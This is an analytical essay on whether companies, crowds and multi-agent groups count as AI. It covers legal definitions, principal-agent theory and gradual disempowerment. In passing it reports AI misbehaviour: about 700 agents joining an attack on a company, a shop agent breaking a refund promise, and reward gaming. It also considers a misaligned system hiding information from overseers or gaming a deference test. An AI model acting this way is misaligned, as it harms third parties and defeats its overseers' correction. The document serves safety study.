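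Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas argue in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) that big advances in intelligence have always been social. Language let people build on the knowledge of earlier generations, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions plan over longer periods than any of their members could. In their example, a Sumerian scribe recorded grain without understanding what the accounting system did for the economy, so the system was in practice more intelligent than he was. They think the next advance will be social too, with billions of people and AI agents working together, and that a single godlike machine may never exist.

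Their most surprising evidence comes from within single models. When developers rewarded language models only for reaching correct answers, the models began to write out their reasoning as a kind of debate, with questions and corrections from different points of view. Encouraging this made the answers more accurate.

Counting one model arguing with itself as a society weakens the contrast between social intelligence and a single godlike machine, because that machine could also be a society. The claim that intelligence is social then no longer rules out such a machine. A group can also act as one agent. The 10,000 agents working on Navier–Stokes shared one model and one goal, and for many safety purposes it hardly matters whether we call them one system or ten thousand.

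*The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) gives a different reason to prefer groups, arguing that breakthroughs will come from groups of AI agents that think differently from one another. The argument relies partly on a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page, in which problem-solvers take turns improving a solution until none of them can improve it further. Suppose a problem has 100 dead ends and each agent gets stuck at 20 of them. Three copies of the same agent would all get stuck at the same 20. If three different agents got stuck independently, they would all get stuck at the same dead end in only 0.8 of the 100 on average (100 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2).

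The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that the theorem more or less assumes its conclusion. It requires that whenever a solution is not the best one, someone available can improve it, so a large enough group with every kind of member is bound to find the best. Real groups are not guaranteed to include such a person. The example's assumption of independence is also optimistic, since models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

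Singer and Garzino Demo suggest that developers can make agents differ by adding randomness to their answers, giving them different roles or points of view, or building them from different data and designs. They think only the last makes agents deeply different, because a model that criticises its own work tends to miss whatever it missed the first time. Seymour Cash's approval of the onion contract is an example. But the Navier–Stokes agents all used the same model, and differences in their instructions were apparently enough, perhaps because software could check the final proof.

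They also argue that AI groups avoid the personal friction that makes disagreement difficult for people. That is true, but friction can be useful, since a human chief executive would probably have lost patience with Claudius's messages about transcendence.

Nenad Tomašev and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, may first appear as a patchwork of limited agents. To produce a financial report, one agent might find a company's accounts, another extract the figures, and a third analyse them, though none could do the whole job alone. Developers who tested each agent separately would miss the abilities of the group. To make such groups safer, Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents trade with one another in controlled markets, with limited access to the outside world. Overseers would keep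 records of what each agent did and track its reputation.

Groups of agents can also form without anyone intending it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that organised themselves, about 700 of which joined an attack on an outside company. This supports Tomašev's view that testing agents one at a time is not enough. It is less clear that markets would help, because rules about prices and reputation restrain agents with different aims, and copies of one model with a shared aim are more like the staff of a ministry than like traders.

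Evans and colleagues would draw on other institutions too. They point out that a court works because the roles of judge, lawyer and juror are well defined, whoever fills them, and they want similarly well-defined roles for AI agents. They also want AI systems in different branches of government to check one another. These ideas are promising, but a judge and jury all running on the same AI model could share the same blind spots.

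### A company with no members

The AI-run shops still depend on people. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs legally employs the staff of its San Francisco shop. In August 2026 Luna, the shop's AI manager, recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. It did so after someone reminded it of its own lateness policy, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). People reviewed the recommendation and carried it out, according to *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026).

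The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued since 2014 that American law would allow software to run a company that has no human members. His method uses a limited liability company (LLC), whose members can write most of its rules themselves. Someone sets up an LLC as its only member, signs an agreement that the company will do whatever a piece of software decides, gives the company some money and then resigns. The company still exists in law, so it can own property, sign contracts and go to court under the software's control. Bayern claimed only that the software could act through a legal person, not that it would become one.

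One objection is that, under the model law many states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 days without a member. Bayern answered that the founder's agreement can override this rule. Two LLCs could also own each other, so each would always have a member.

Another objection, pressed by the lawyer Matthew Scherer, is that courts would reject this reading of the law because the legislators who wrote it never meant to let software control companies. Bayern replied in 2019 that his method has to work in only one state, since other states generally recognise companies formed there. He added that a founder could get almost the same effect by keeping a human member who has no real power. No court appears to have ruled on such a company, so the legal question is open. But Bayern's last point is hard to answer, because it is much easier to require a human name on a form than to ensure that the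 person makes any decisions.

Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, accepted in 2018 that such companies were possible but thought they would be dangerous, because nobody could imprison one and criminals might find them useful. He doubted that states would ban them, since states compete to register companies.

A company without members could be a clear example of a company with goals of its own, which the history of the tobacco industry did not provide. If it kept accumulating money with no owners, managers or employees, nobody's greed could explain it. Having no members would not make the company intelligent, though. If the software in charge were a short program that collected rent on a building and paid the bills, the company would be a legal person with very little intelligence.

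## What legal definitions of AI include and exclude

If software ran a company that had no human members, regulators would have to decide whether their AI rules applied to the software, the company or both. Philosophers can leave a word's boundaries vague, as Schwitzgebel did, but a business needs to know what the European Union's AI rules cover, because the EU can fine it up to 7% of its worldwide turnover for the worst breaches.

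### Four definitions

Article 3 of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, defines an AI system as "a machine-based system" designed to work with at least some autonomy, which may keep adapting after people start using it. The system has "explicit or implicit objectives" and "infers" from its input which outputs to produce. An output might be a decision, a recommendation, a prediction or a piece of content, and it can affect a physical or virtual environment.

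The EU took most of these words from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The OECD definition, revised in 2023, is almost the same but doesn't require that anyone designed the system to be autonomous. It adds only that AI systems "vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment".

American law still defines AI in wording that the OECD has dropped but Aspen Digital keeps in its collection of definitions. The U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2024), a chapter that Congress enacted in January 2021, defines AI as "a machine-based system" that predicts, recommends or decides things that affect real or virtual environments, in pursuit of "human-defined objectives". The system perceives its surroundings through "machine and human-based inputs", turns these perceptions into models "through analysis in an automated manner", and uses the models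 to work out options.

Because the American definition refers to "human-defined" objectives, a strict reading would exclude an AI system in so far as it pursued a goal that it had picked up during training and that nobody had intended. AI safety researchers worry most about this kind of system. A court would probably find that the system also had objectives that people gave it. The OECD avoided the problem by replacing "human-defined" with "explicit or implicit".

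Congress had written a very different definition in 2018, in section 238(g) of the defence authorisation act for 2019. Aspen Digital's *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act* reproduces it. It doesn't require AI to be machine-based, and it lists five things that AI "includes":

- an artificial system that works "under varying and unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight", or that learns from data
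- an artificial system that can do work calling for humanlike abilities such as planning or communication, whether people developed it in "computer software, physical hardware, or other context"
- an artificial system designed "to think or act like a human"
- a set of techniques, such as machine learning, for approximating a cognitive task
- an artificial system "designed to act rationally", with software agents and robots as examples

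Congress wrote this list for a single section about military AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019) noted that the US government still had no official definition. But other officials later borrowed the list, and in 2024 the White House budget office used it in its rules on federal agencies' use of AI.

None of the four definitions appears to have changed by December 2026. The American statute still had the same wording in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* in August. Congressman Harrigan's (2026) *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* proposed rewriting other parts of section 238 and adding a definition of artificial general intelligence, but it did not change the 2018 list.

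### How much the word "machine-based" excludes

The table applies each definition to an ordinary company, a crowd that votes (such as the World Team), a person whose brain implant turns attempted speech into text, and a chip carrying living neurons.

| | EU AI Act | OECD | US Code | 2019 defence act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Out: not "machine-based" | Out: not "machine-based" | Out: not "machine-based", and people do the analysis | Arguably in: "other context", "designed to act rationally" |
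| Voting crowd | Out: not "machine-based" | Out: not "machine-based" | Out: analysis not "automated" | Doubtful: "other context" might cover an organised vote |
| Person with implant | Person out, implant's software in: it "infers" | Same as EU | Person out, software in: brain signals are "human-based inputs" | Person out: not "artificial". Software in: it learns from data |
| Neurons on a chip | Probably in, under official guidelines | Unclear: depends on "machine-based" | Unclear: depends on "machine-based" | Probably in, if they learn: "other context" |

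The term "machine-based" accounts for nearly everything the OECD definition of AI excludes. Without it, the definition would cover any system that has objectives and infers from its input what to do, including a company that studies its sales figures and decides to build a factory, or a dog that smells food and goes to find it.

Without the word, the EU definition would still exclude the dog and the person with the implant, because nobody designed them. A company is harder to exclude, since its founders did design it. The best remaining argument is that a company lacks autonomy. *Recital 12*, in the EU AI Act's explanatory preamble, describes autonomy as some independence from human involvement, which a company can hardly have when people make its decisions.

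The American statute would exclude most companies even without the term "machine-based", because it requires automated analysis. When marketing staff read customer complaints and work out what is wrong with a product, for example, their analysis is not automated.

The EU definition is also part of a law that gives companies a different role, that of *provider*. Article 3 defines a provider, roughly, as a person, company or public body that develops an AI system and offers it under its own name. Providers owe most of the duties under the Act. If a company were an AI system, it would need a provider of its own, presumably its founders. The Act also requires providers to make sure that people know when they are talking to an AI system, so callers to such a company might have to be told that they had reached one.

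Crowds usually vote through a website, and neither the voters nor the website is an AI system under the EU AI Act. The voters aren't a machine, and the website only adds up votes by a fixed rule. Recital 12 of the Act excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. If the organisers added a model that learned which voters gave good advice and weighted their votes accordingly, that model would probably be an AI system, but the crowd still would not.

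The law similarly separates the person with the implant from the decoder that turns brain signals into words, treating the decoder as an AI system and the person as its user. Engelbart instead credited the intelligence to the person and the tools together. The legal separation suits regulators, who can order a manufacturer to fix a faulty decoder but have no similar power over the patient.

### Whether a firm is a system "designed to act rationally"

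Of these laws, only the 2019 act offers much support for calling firms AI. Its wording seems to come from Russell and Norvig's textbook, which sorts definitions of AI by whether they concern thinking or acting, and by whether the standard is human or rational. Kuipers had used the same textbook to argue that large companies are intelligent agents, so his argument is easy to apply to the act.

The word "artificial" doesn't rule out companies. Chief Justice John Marshall called a corporation "an artificial being, invisible, intangible" in the 1819 US Supreme Court case Dartmouth College v. Woodward. Founders and their lawyers also design a company to make decisions that serve its goals. The statute mentions software agents and robots, but only after the word "including", which normally introduces examples rather than a complete list. The phrase "other context" is even broader, since it suggests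 that an artificial system doesn't have to consist of software or hardware.

A court would almost certainly reject this reading anyway, because judges interpret general words by the words around them. Prosecutors accused John Yates, a fishing captain, of having undersized fish thrown overboard to hide them from an inspector, and charged him under a law against destroying any "record, document, or tangible object". A fish is a tangible object, but in 2015 the Supreme Court decided by five votes to four that the law didn't cover fish, because Congress had passed it after an accounting scandal and the surrounding words were about records. Similarly, the phrase "designed to act rationally" appears alongside robots, neural networks and machine learning, and a company looks out of place among them.

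The purpose of section 238 also suggests that its definition of AI excludes companies. The section told the Secretary of Defense to coordinate the department's work on developing and deploying AI. If that definition included companies, the Pentagon's AI officials would have to coordinate the development of every contractor's management structure. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2018) called the definition quite broad, but its lawyers meant that it ranged from today's specialised systems to artificial general intelligence.

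The literal wording of the definition probably covers firms, but the law almost certainly doesn't treat them as AI. Congress didn't limit the definition to machines and relied on readers to know what it meant. That works well as long as everyone shares the ordinary idea of AI, but it would work badly if a wider definition that included firms became common.

### Living neurons that play Pong

The meaning of "machine-based" is not always clear, because people have begun to build computers out of living cells. The best-known example is DishBrain, which Brett Kagan and colleagues at the Australian company Cortical Labs described in 2022. They grew about 800,000 neurons, taken from mice or derived from human stem cells, on a chip covered with electrodes and connected the chip to a simplified version of the video game Pong.

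The neurons received the ball's position as electrical pulses. The location of the active electrode indicated where the ball was relative to the paddle, and the pulses came faster as the ball got closer. Activity in other parts of the culture moved the paddle up or down. If the paddle hit the ball, the neurons received a brief, regular burst of stimulation. If it missed, they received about four seconds of random stimulation, and the ball started again.

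This feedback replaces a reward, since there is no obvious way to reward cells in a dish. Kagan and colleagues based it on the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory that living systems act to make their surroundings more predictable. The random stimulation was designed to be unpredictable, and the neurons could avoid it only by hitting the ball.

The neurons' rallies were longer in the last 15 minutes of a 20-minute session than in the first five. Cultures that got no feedback didn't improve, which suggests that stimulation alone was not enough. But the improvement was small, and the rallies stayed very short.

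Kagan and colleagues used "sentience" in their title to mean responding to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes, but most people would take it to mean having feelings. Fuat Balcı and a large group of other neuroscientists objected in the same journal in 2023 that the evidence didn't support claims of intelligence or sentience. In 2024 Vincent Strong and colleagues connected a lump of gel to the same game, Pong, and found that it improved too, by up to about 10%. The gel has no cells, but ions move through it when a current passes, and their positions keep a trace of earlier stimulation. This result shows that getting slightly better at Pong is weak evidence of anything like a mind, though it doesn't show that the neurons failed to learn.

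In 2025 Cortical Labs began selling the CL1 for about $35,000. The device contains human neurons on a chip, with pumps and temperature controls that keep them alive for up to six months. Customers write ordinary programs that send signals to the neurons and read their responses.

The CL1 looks like a machine because it was built deliberately and is sold with instructions, but living cells do the most interesting part of its work. The European Commission addressed such cases in its *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (February 2025), which interpret "machine-based" to include quantum computers, as well as biological or organic systems that provide computational capacity. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively, but regulators will presumably start from them.

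To count as an AI system under the Act, a CL1 must still infer how to produce its outputs, so the scientific dispute about whether its neurons learn affects its legal status. The device probably qualifies if the neurons work out how to move the paddle, but probably doesn't if they only react to stimulation. For now this rarely matters, because the Act exempts systems developed and used solely for research.

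Taken literally, the Commission's wording covers far more than neurons on chips. A human brain is a biological system that provides computational capacity, at least according to the cognitive scientists who call it a computer. So was an office full of people employed to do calculations, who were themselves once called computers. A modern company could then qualify as a "machine-based" system that runs on its employees, even though that term seems to exclude companies.

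The Commission can't have meant this, and was presumably thinking of cells grown as a component, like a manufactured chip. Even so, European law no longer excludes everything biological. It excludes people but includes at least some of their cells. That distinction is sensible, because people already have legal rights and duties, whereas courts can't try or imprison a dish of neurons. It also addresses Schwitzgebel's worry about devices that contain living neural tissue better than a definition limited to digital computers would.

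The guidelines are stricter about some conventional programs. They exclude, for example, a chess program that searches through possible moves and scores the positions by fixed rules, without learning from data. Deep Blue worked in much the same way when it beat Kasparov in 1997, so the EU could end up classifying a dish of neurons that barely plays Pong as AI while excluding Deep Blue. Regulators have little reason to worry about Deep Blue, however, and the Commission warns that the definition "should not be applied mechanically".

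### Human workers presented as AI

People sometimes have a financial reason to care what counts as AI. Nate was an American company whose app promised to complete purchases on any shopping website with a single tap. Its founder, Albert Saniger, raised more than $40 million from investors by saying the app ran on the company's own AI. In April 2025, federal prosecutors in New York charged him with securities fraud and wire fraud (*Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*). They allege that contract workers overseas, many of them in the Philippines, filled in the orders by hand. Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reported that, according to the prosecutors, the company relied entirely on these workers and its automation rate was effectively zero.

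Saniger pleaded not guilty, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025), and the court released him on a $250,000 bond that lets him live in Spain. There appears to have been no verdict as of December 2026.

If the allegations are true, Nate might still have had an artificial intelligence under the wide definition, which includes companies. Someone would have deliberately organised hundreds of people, given them procedures to follow, and connected them to an app so that together they could buy anything on the internet.

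That would be a poor defence in court. Fraud depends on what investors understood and whether the founder misled them, and these investors took "AI" to mean software. Prosecutors also accuse Saniger of telling investors that the app needed human intervention only in rare cases, and no definition of AI would make that true.

The investors had good reason to care whether software or people did the work. Suppose, using invented figures, that a worker on $6 an hour takes five minutes to place an order, so each order costs 50 cents and a million cost $500,000. If software can place an order for a cent, a million cost $10,000, and the company can handle a sudden rush without hiring anyone. A customer might not notice any difference between the two companies, but the one using software is worth far more. The narrow definition reflects this difference because software can be copied more cheaply than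 workers can be hired.

If "AI" covered both software and people, investors would need another term for the software, such as "automated" or "machine AI". Fraud would still be illegal, but until everyone adopted the new term, dishonest founders could use "AI" in whichever sense suited them.

### When the name changes and the definition doesn't

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), that directs federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The order applies to official documents and communications, according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026). Agencies don't have to change documents they have already issued, and the order sets no deadline for switching.

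According to Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), the order defines Super Intelligence by referring to the existing legal definition of AI, so the term covers the same systems as before. A simple learning program that an agency uses to filter spam therefore counts as a Super Intelligence, though it is nowhere near a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

Trump defended the new name on 4 December, saying, "It's not artificial, it's super" (quoted in Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). Some agencies were still writing "AI" by then. Meanwhile, the White House website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* had applied the new name to older policies. It lists a 2025 order about exporting American AI technology as "The American SI Stack".

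The lawyer Dickey pointed out in *AI by any other name?* that the order creates work for anyone who has to keep terminology consistent but doesn't change the law. The law may still change later. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, which made the draft due on 28 November. If Congress defined Super Intelligence as something that exceeds human ability and put that definition into existing AI laws, those laws would no longer apply to most of the systems they now cover.

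The Commission's guidelines did the reverse of Trump's order. They kept the wording of the EU definition but interpreted "machine-based" to include some living cells as well as silicon. A term's name and its scope can therefore change separately, and only scope decides who has to obey a rule. Persuading the public to call companies "slow AI" does not subject them to the AI Act. That would require changing the definition, which would have the same legal effect whatever people called companies.

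Still, an official who reads that an agency is buying Super Intelligence can't tell from the name whether the agency is getting a spam filter or a system that could outthink the whole department. The wide definition would cause a similar problem, since "an AI refused the loan" could mean that a program or a bank refused it.

### What lawyers want from a definition

In *Defining the Scope of AI Regulations* (2023), the legal scholar Jonas Schuett set out the requirements for a good legal definition. It should not cover cases that the law has no reason to regulate, or miss cases that the law needs to regulate. It should be precise enough to give a clear answer in a particular case. People without expert knowledge should be able to understand it, and officials should be able to apply it without much effort, using information they can get. It should also be flexible enough to remain useful as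 technology changes.

*Recital 12* of the EU AI Act calls for both legal certainty and room for rapid technological development, and lawyers at the firm CMS think these aims conflict. CMS's *"AI systems" within the meaning of the AI Act* describes the resulting definition as one that commits lawmakers to the absolute minimum. For example, the phrase "may exhibit adaptiveness" covers systems whether or not they adapt.

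A wide definition of AI is flexible, since it would not need rewriting if someone replaced chips with neurons, or employees with software. It would also miss very little, because it would cover almost anything intelligent that people had made or altered. It is fairly easy to understand in the abstract, but less so when applied to examples.

The broad definition does badly on the other criteria. Officials would have to check medical records, and possibly school reports, to find out whether a person's intelligence had been deliberately altered. Nobody could say precisely when a group of friends who run a market stall had become an organisation with an intelligence of its own. Above all, the definition would cover far too much. A law that made developers test every AI before release would also apply to new companies, and perhaps to patients leaving hospital with an implant.

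A defender of a broad definition could answer that Schuett judged whether a definition covers too much by the purpose of the particular law. A law meant to protect people from both powerful organisations and powerful software could rightly cover both, but it would not need the term "AI". Schuett thought that even the ordinary definitions of AI fail his tests, and advised lawmakers to name the specific techniques, uses or abilities that create the risk. In the 1970s, for example, Congress required American lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, without deciding whether banks are intelligent. The duty is the same whether a loan officer or a program makes the decision.

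## What a wide definition adds to AI safety and what it costs

A definition too broad for a statute might still be useful in AI safety, because researchers face no fines for how they define a word. The wide definition would include companies and ministries among the systems the field studies, which would be worthwhile if it led researchers to something they would otherwise miss. But researchers can also compare companies with AI systems under the narrow definition, so the wide one adds only what that comparison can't provide.

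### Contracts and rewards

The most practical benefit would be knowledge about how to direct an agent that one can't fully instruct. Economists have studied this for decades as the *principal-agent problem*, in which one person (the principal) relies on another (the agent) but can't fully watch the work or describe it in advance. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues that AI developers face much the same problem.

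Developers often train a system with a *reward function*, a rule that scores what the system does. OpenAI once rewarded a program for the points it earned in a boat-racing video game. The program learned to circle the same targets, collecting points, and never finished the race. The developers had left finishing the race out of the reward, much as people leave things out of contracts. For example, a buyer might agree to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday without settling what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

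A *complete contract* would set the agent's pay for every action in every circumstance. Nobody can write one, for reasons that also apply to AI rewards. Neither a lawyer nor a programmer can think of every situation, and working through more of them takes time and money. A contract can't usefully reward something a court can't verify, such as whether an employee was really concentrating, and developers can't reward a quality they don't know how to make a system learn. Lawyers and developers may also leave gaps deliberately, because they expect to know more later and can then renegotiate the contract or revise the reward. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that wrong rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

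*Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies this reasoning to language models. A complete contract with a chatbot would need the right reward for every possible answer to every possible question, and there are far too many of both. Developers therefore need to know how to choose a good incomplete reward, and economists have studied the equivalent problem for contracts.

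One of their answers is to sell the firm to the agent. If a manager's decisions affect profits more than the owner's do, the manager can buy the business and keep the profits, which gives the manager a strong reason to decide well. The equivalent for an AI system would be to give it everything people care about as its goal, but the original problem was that developers didn't know how to do that. A more modest version would reward a system for wider results as well as its immediate task. Google's photo software, for example, once labelled Black people as gorillas. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that the reward for a system that tags photos on a social network could also depend on the network's growth and publicity, both of which would suffer from such a mistake.

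Giving an AI system a company's goals would work when the company's interests match the public's. A tobacco company that did this in the 1950s would have had a very capable tool for hiding the link between smoking and cancer.

### A bonus that lowers total value

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom produced a more useful result in 1991, when they showed that rewarding the measurable parts of a job may damage the rest. One of their examples was a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores.

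Suppose, with invented figures, that a teacher has ten hours a week to divide between practice for a test, which the school can measure, and creative problem-solving, which it can't. Spending *t* hours on either task is worth 20*t* − *t*² points to the pupils, so both matter equally and each extra hour on a task is worth a little less than the one before.

Left alone, the teacher would spend four hours on practice. The teacher dislikes departing from this, and would want $10 × (*m* − 4)² in compensation for spending *m* hours on practice instead. If the school pays a bonus that works out at *b* dollars per hour of practice, the teacher will choose *m* to maximise

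$$bm - 10(m-4)^2$$

One more hour earns the teacher *b* dollars but adds annoyance equivalent to losing about 20(*m* − 4) dollars. The teacher stops when these are equal, at *m* = 4 + *b*/20.

| Bonus per hour of practice | Hours on practice | Hours on problem-solving | Value of practice | Value of problem-solving | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 4 | 6 | 64 | 84 | 148 |
| $20 | 5 | 5 | 75 | 75 | 150 |
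| $60 | 7 | 3 | 91 | 51 | 142 |
| $120 | 10 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

A small bonus helps because the teacher was slightly neglecting the test, but a large one makes the pupils worse off than no bonus. At $120, the total is a third below its peak. The school sees only the test results, which improve every time it raises the bonus, so it would conclude that the largest bonus worked best. The example assumes that a bonus can't make the teacher work longer. If it could, a somewhat larger bonus might be worthwhile.

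Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this to self-driving cars. Engineers can easily reward a car for arriving quickly, but not for helping traffic flow by making room for other drivers. The car might drive better overall if engineers rewarded speed less than they could. An AI system that writes software poses a similar problem, because developers can automatically check whether its code passes tests, but not whether other programmers will be able to maintain it.

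Developers already do something similar when they train a language model on people's ratings of its answers. They commonly add a penalty for moving too far from the model's earlier behavior. Like the teacher's reluctance to give up problem-solving, the penalty limits how much of that behavior is lost in raising the ratings.

### What a contract leaves to courts and customs

The comparison with contracts fails in an important respect. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room. When someone later puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over because its reward includes nothing about vases. A person would walk around the vase, even if their contract paid only for moving boxes.

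The person does so because courts and customs fill the gaps in the contract. Someone who broke the vase might have to pay for it, lose the job or feel ashamed, and both sides know this when they make the agreement. The robot has no such background. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore suspect that alignment will need AI systems that can work out what outside norms require. They don't think developers could simply install a list of norms, because the right action depends on the circumstances. For example, breaking the vase would be acceptable if the boxes contained equipment for treating trauma patients.

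Language models have closed part of this gap since 2018, because they learn a great deal about customs from human writing. Any current model could explain why a mover should avoid the vase, but a model can explain a norm without following it. In Andon Labs' simulation, a model promised a customer a refund and never paid it, though it could presumably have explained that sellers should keep such promises. A human shopkeeper who did the same would risk their reputation and a lawsuit, and an AI agent has much less to lose from either.

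One difference seems to favour AI. Employees arrive with their own interests, whereas developers choose what to train a system to do. But if training produces a goal that the developers didn't intend, the system may have a reason to protect that goal, for example by withholding information from people who would change it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest a possible test of a system's goals, based on an economic model in which job applicants reveal their ability by getting a degree that less able people would find too hard. When a human overrules an AI system, the system loses more the further its goals are from the human's. Willingness to ask for human decisions might therefore be evidence of good goals. A system could cheat by asking only when the human is likely to agree, so overseers would have to look at what it asked about as well as how often.

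None of this requires anyone to call a company an AI. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe Google in passing as "also an artificial agent", but their argument doesn't depend on the remark. Many of their best examples, such as teachers and box movers, fall outside even the wide definition because they are ordinary people whose intelligence nobody has made or deliberately altered. A researcher who looked for lessons only among the things the wide definition counts as AI would miss these examples.

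### Institutions that need people

Giving each AI system good rewards wouldn't prevent harms that no single system causes. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, argued early on that AI could cause human extinction through many systems interacting with one another and with people. The systems wouldn't have to be smarter than humans. A virus can kill a much larger and more complicated organism just by copying itself faster than the immune system can respond.

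They noted that once one person can delegate a task to one AI system, many people will soon be delegating to many systems. They therefore wanted research on how people and institutions with different aims could jointly oversee many systems. Their definition of an "AI system" suits this purpose because it covers any collection of one or more automated decision-making units, whether or not the units cooperate. The units must be automated, though, so an ordinary company doesn't qualify.

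In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) build on this idea to argue that companies and states have served people largely because these institutions needed them. This is the less comforting of the two explanations for the progress Gopnik described.

People influence institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or refusing to buy things, but also by being necessary. A government that depends on income tax has a reason to keep its citizens healthy and educated, and one that depends on human soldiers has to worry that they will refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence matters more than it seems, because we have never seen what happens without it. The nearest thing to a test is the *rentier state*, a country whose government lives on revenue from something like oil. Such governments tend to be less responsive to their citizens,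 whose taxes they don't need.

AI could make many more governments and companies independent of people. In the United States, labour has received about 60% of national output for over a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. If AI did most of the work, people would lose wages and therefore much of their power as customers. The state would get its taxes from AI profits and could use AI for policing. This could happen without any AI system seeking power or anyone planning the change, because firms and countries that kept people in charge would lose to faster competitors that didn't. Kulveit and colleagues quote an example from Critch and Stuart Russell in which automated companies prefer to trade with each other because the deals go through faster, and eventually form a "production web" that has no commercial reason to look after people.

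Using one institution to correct another may only move the problem from the first to the second. If the state taxed AI companies and gave everyone an income, people would not starve, but they would rely on a government that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how many major business decisions AI systems make, taxing AI revenue to support human participation, and studying "ecosystem alignment". They also say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the process.

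### Who would lose power

A set of notes on the Alignment Forum, *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, questions whether everyone would lose power. It accepts that people may stop earning wages but points out that they would still own the machines. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to human owners, and if the systems do earn wages, governments can tax them. Ownership would probably be very unequal, so most people could lose their influence while a few gained enormously. But presidents and the heads of AI companies would have honest AI advisers to warn them if developers had solved alignment, and these leaders would be few enough to reach an agreement. The notes estimate that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

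A defender can reply that owning something on paper doesn't guarantee control of it. British taxes go to His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king can't decide how to spend them. However, English kings lost that power through open conflict. Charles I was executed after losing a civil war over who should rule, and Parliament later replaced James II. If people with power today saw that they were losing it, they would presumably fight to keep it too.

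*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) objects mainly that scenarios like that of Kulveit and colleagues leave out conflict. The feedback in these scenarios only makes matters worse, as when richer AI companies buy more political influence. Societies also produce feedback in the other direction, because people notice what is happening, form movements and change the rules. Just as a rumour that a bank is failing can cause a run that makes it fail, the expectation of very powerful AI could set off an upheaval before the technology arrives. Jedlička calls this upheaval a *social singularity*.

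This makes a smooth slide into powerlessness less likely, but it isn't entirely reassuring. Strikes work because employers need workers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that need to disappear, so resistance would have to come early. People would lose leverage while they waited, which weakens the suggestion in *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* that they can mostly leave the problem until it appears because a gradual change gives them time to respond.

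On the narrower question of who loses power, the critics seem to be right that a small elite could protect itself more easily than Kulveit and colleagues allow. For most people, though, losing power to machines might not be very different from losing it to the machines' owners.

This research applies the word "alignment" to institutions, but not the word "AI". Kulveit and colleagues explicitly use "alignment" for how far a system satisfies what people want, whether that system is an AI or a society's economy. They need the distinction between AI and institutions because the danger they describe is that AI will replace people inside institutions. If a government staffed by people already counted as an AI, they would need another word for the systems that could replace its staff.

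### Aligning AI and institutions together

Other researchers want to work on AI and institutions at the same time. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that an AI system can do what its operator wants and still cause harm if the operator wants the wrong thing. In the paper's main example, a user wants meaningful connection with other people. The recommendation software records only how much the user clicks and scrolls. The company that runs it looks at the number of daily users, and investors look at quarterly revenue. Each stage retains less information about what the user cared about, until nobody is responding to it.

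Edelman and colleagues attribute part of the problem to how economists and AI developers represent values. A list of preferences records that someone chose to keep scrolling, but not whether the choice came from interest or addiction. Written instructions to an AI system can express more, but the system still has to interpret them. Edelman and colleagues propose *thick models of value*, which would record why people care about something and distinguish lasting values from passing urges. If a user asked for health advice, for instance, an assistant might find out that they wanted energy and enjoyment rather than the longest possible life.

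Edelman and colleagues accept that these models are still mostly theoretical. A more serious doubt is whether better information would change what companies do. Cigarette makers knew their customers didn't want cancer and sold them cigarettes anyway, and a social network that understood loneliness might just use that knowledge to sell more advertising aimed at lonely people. Edelman and colleagues also propose new market mechanisms and faster regulators. These seem more likely to help, because they could change what a company gains by ignoring its users' values.

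Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas proposed in 2026 that AI systems in different branches of government check one another. Like the work above, their proposal would redesign an institution because AI is entering it. This gives AI safety researchers a good reason to learn from economists and lawyers, whether or not the institution was an AI beforehand.

### An argument that also applies to companies

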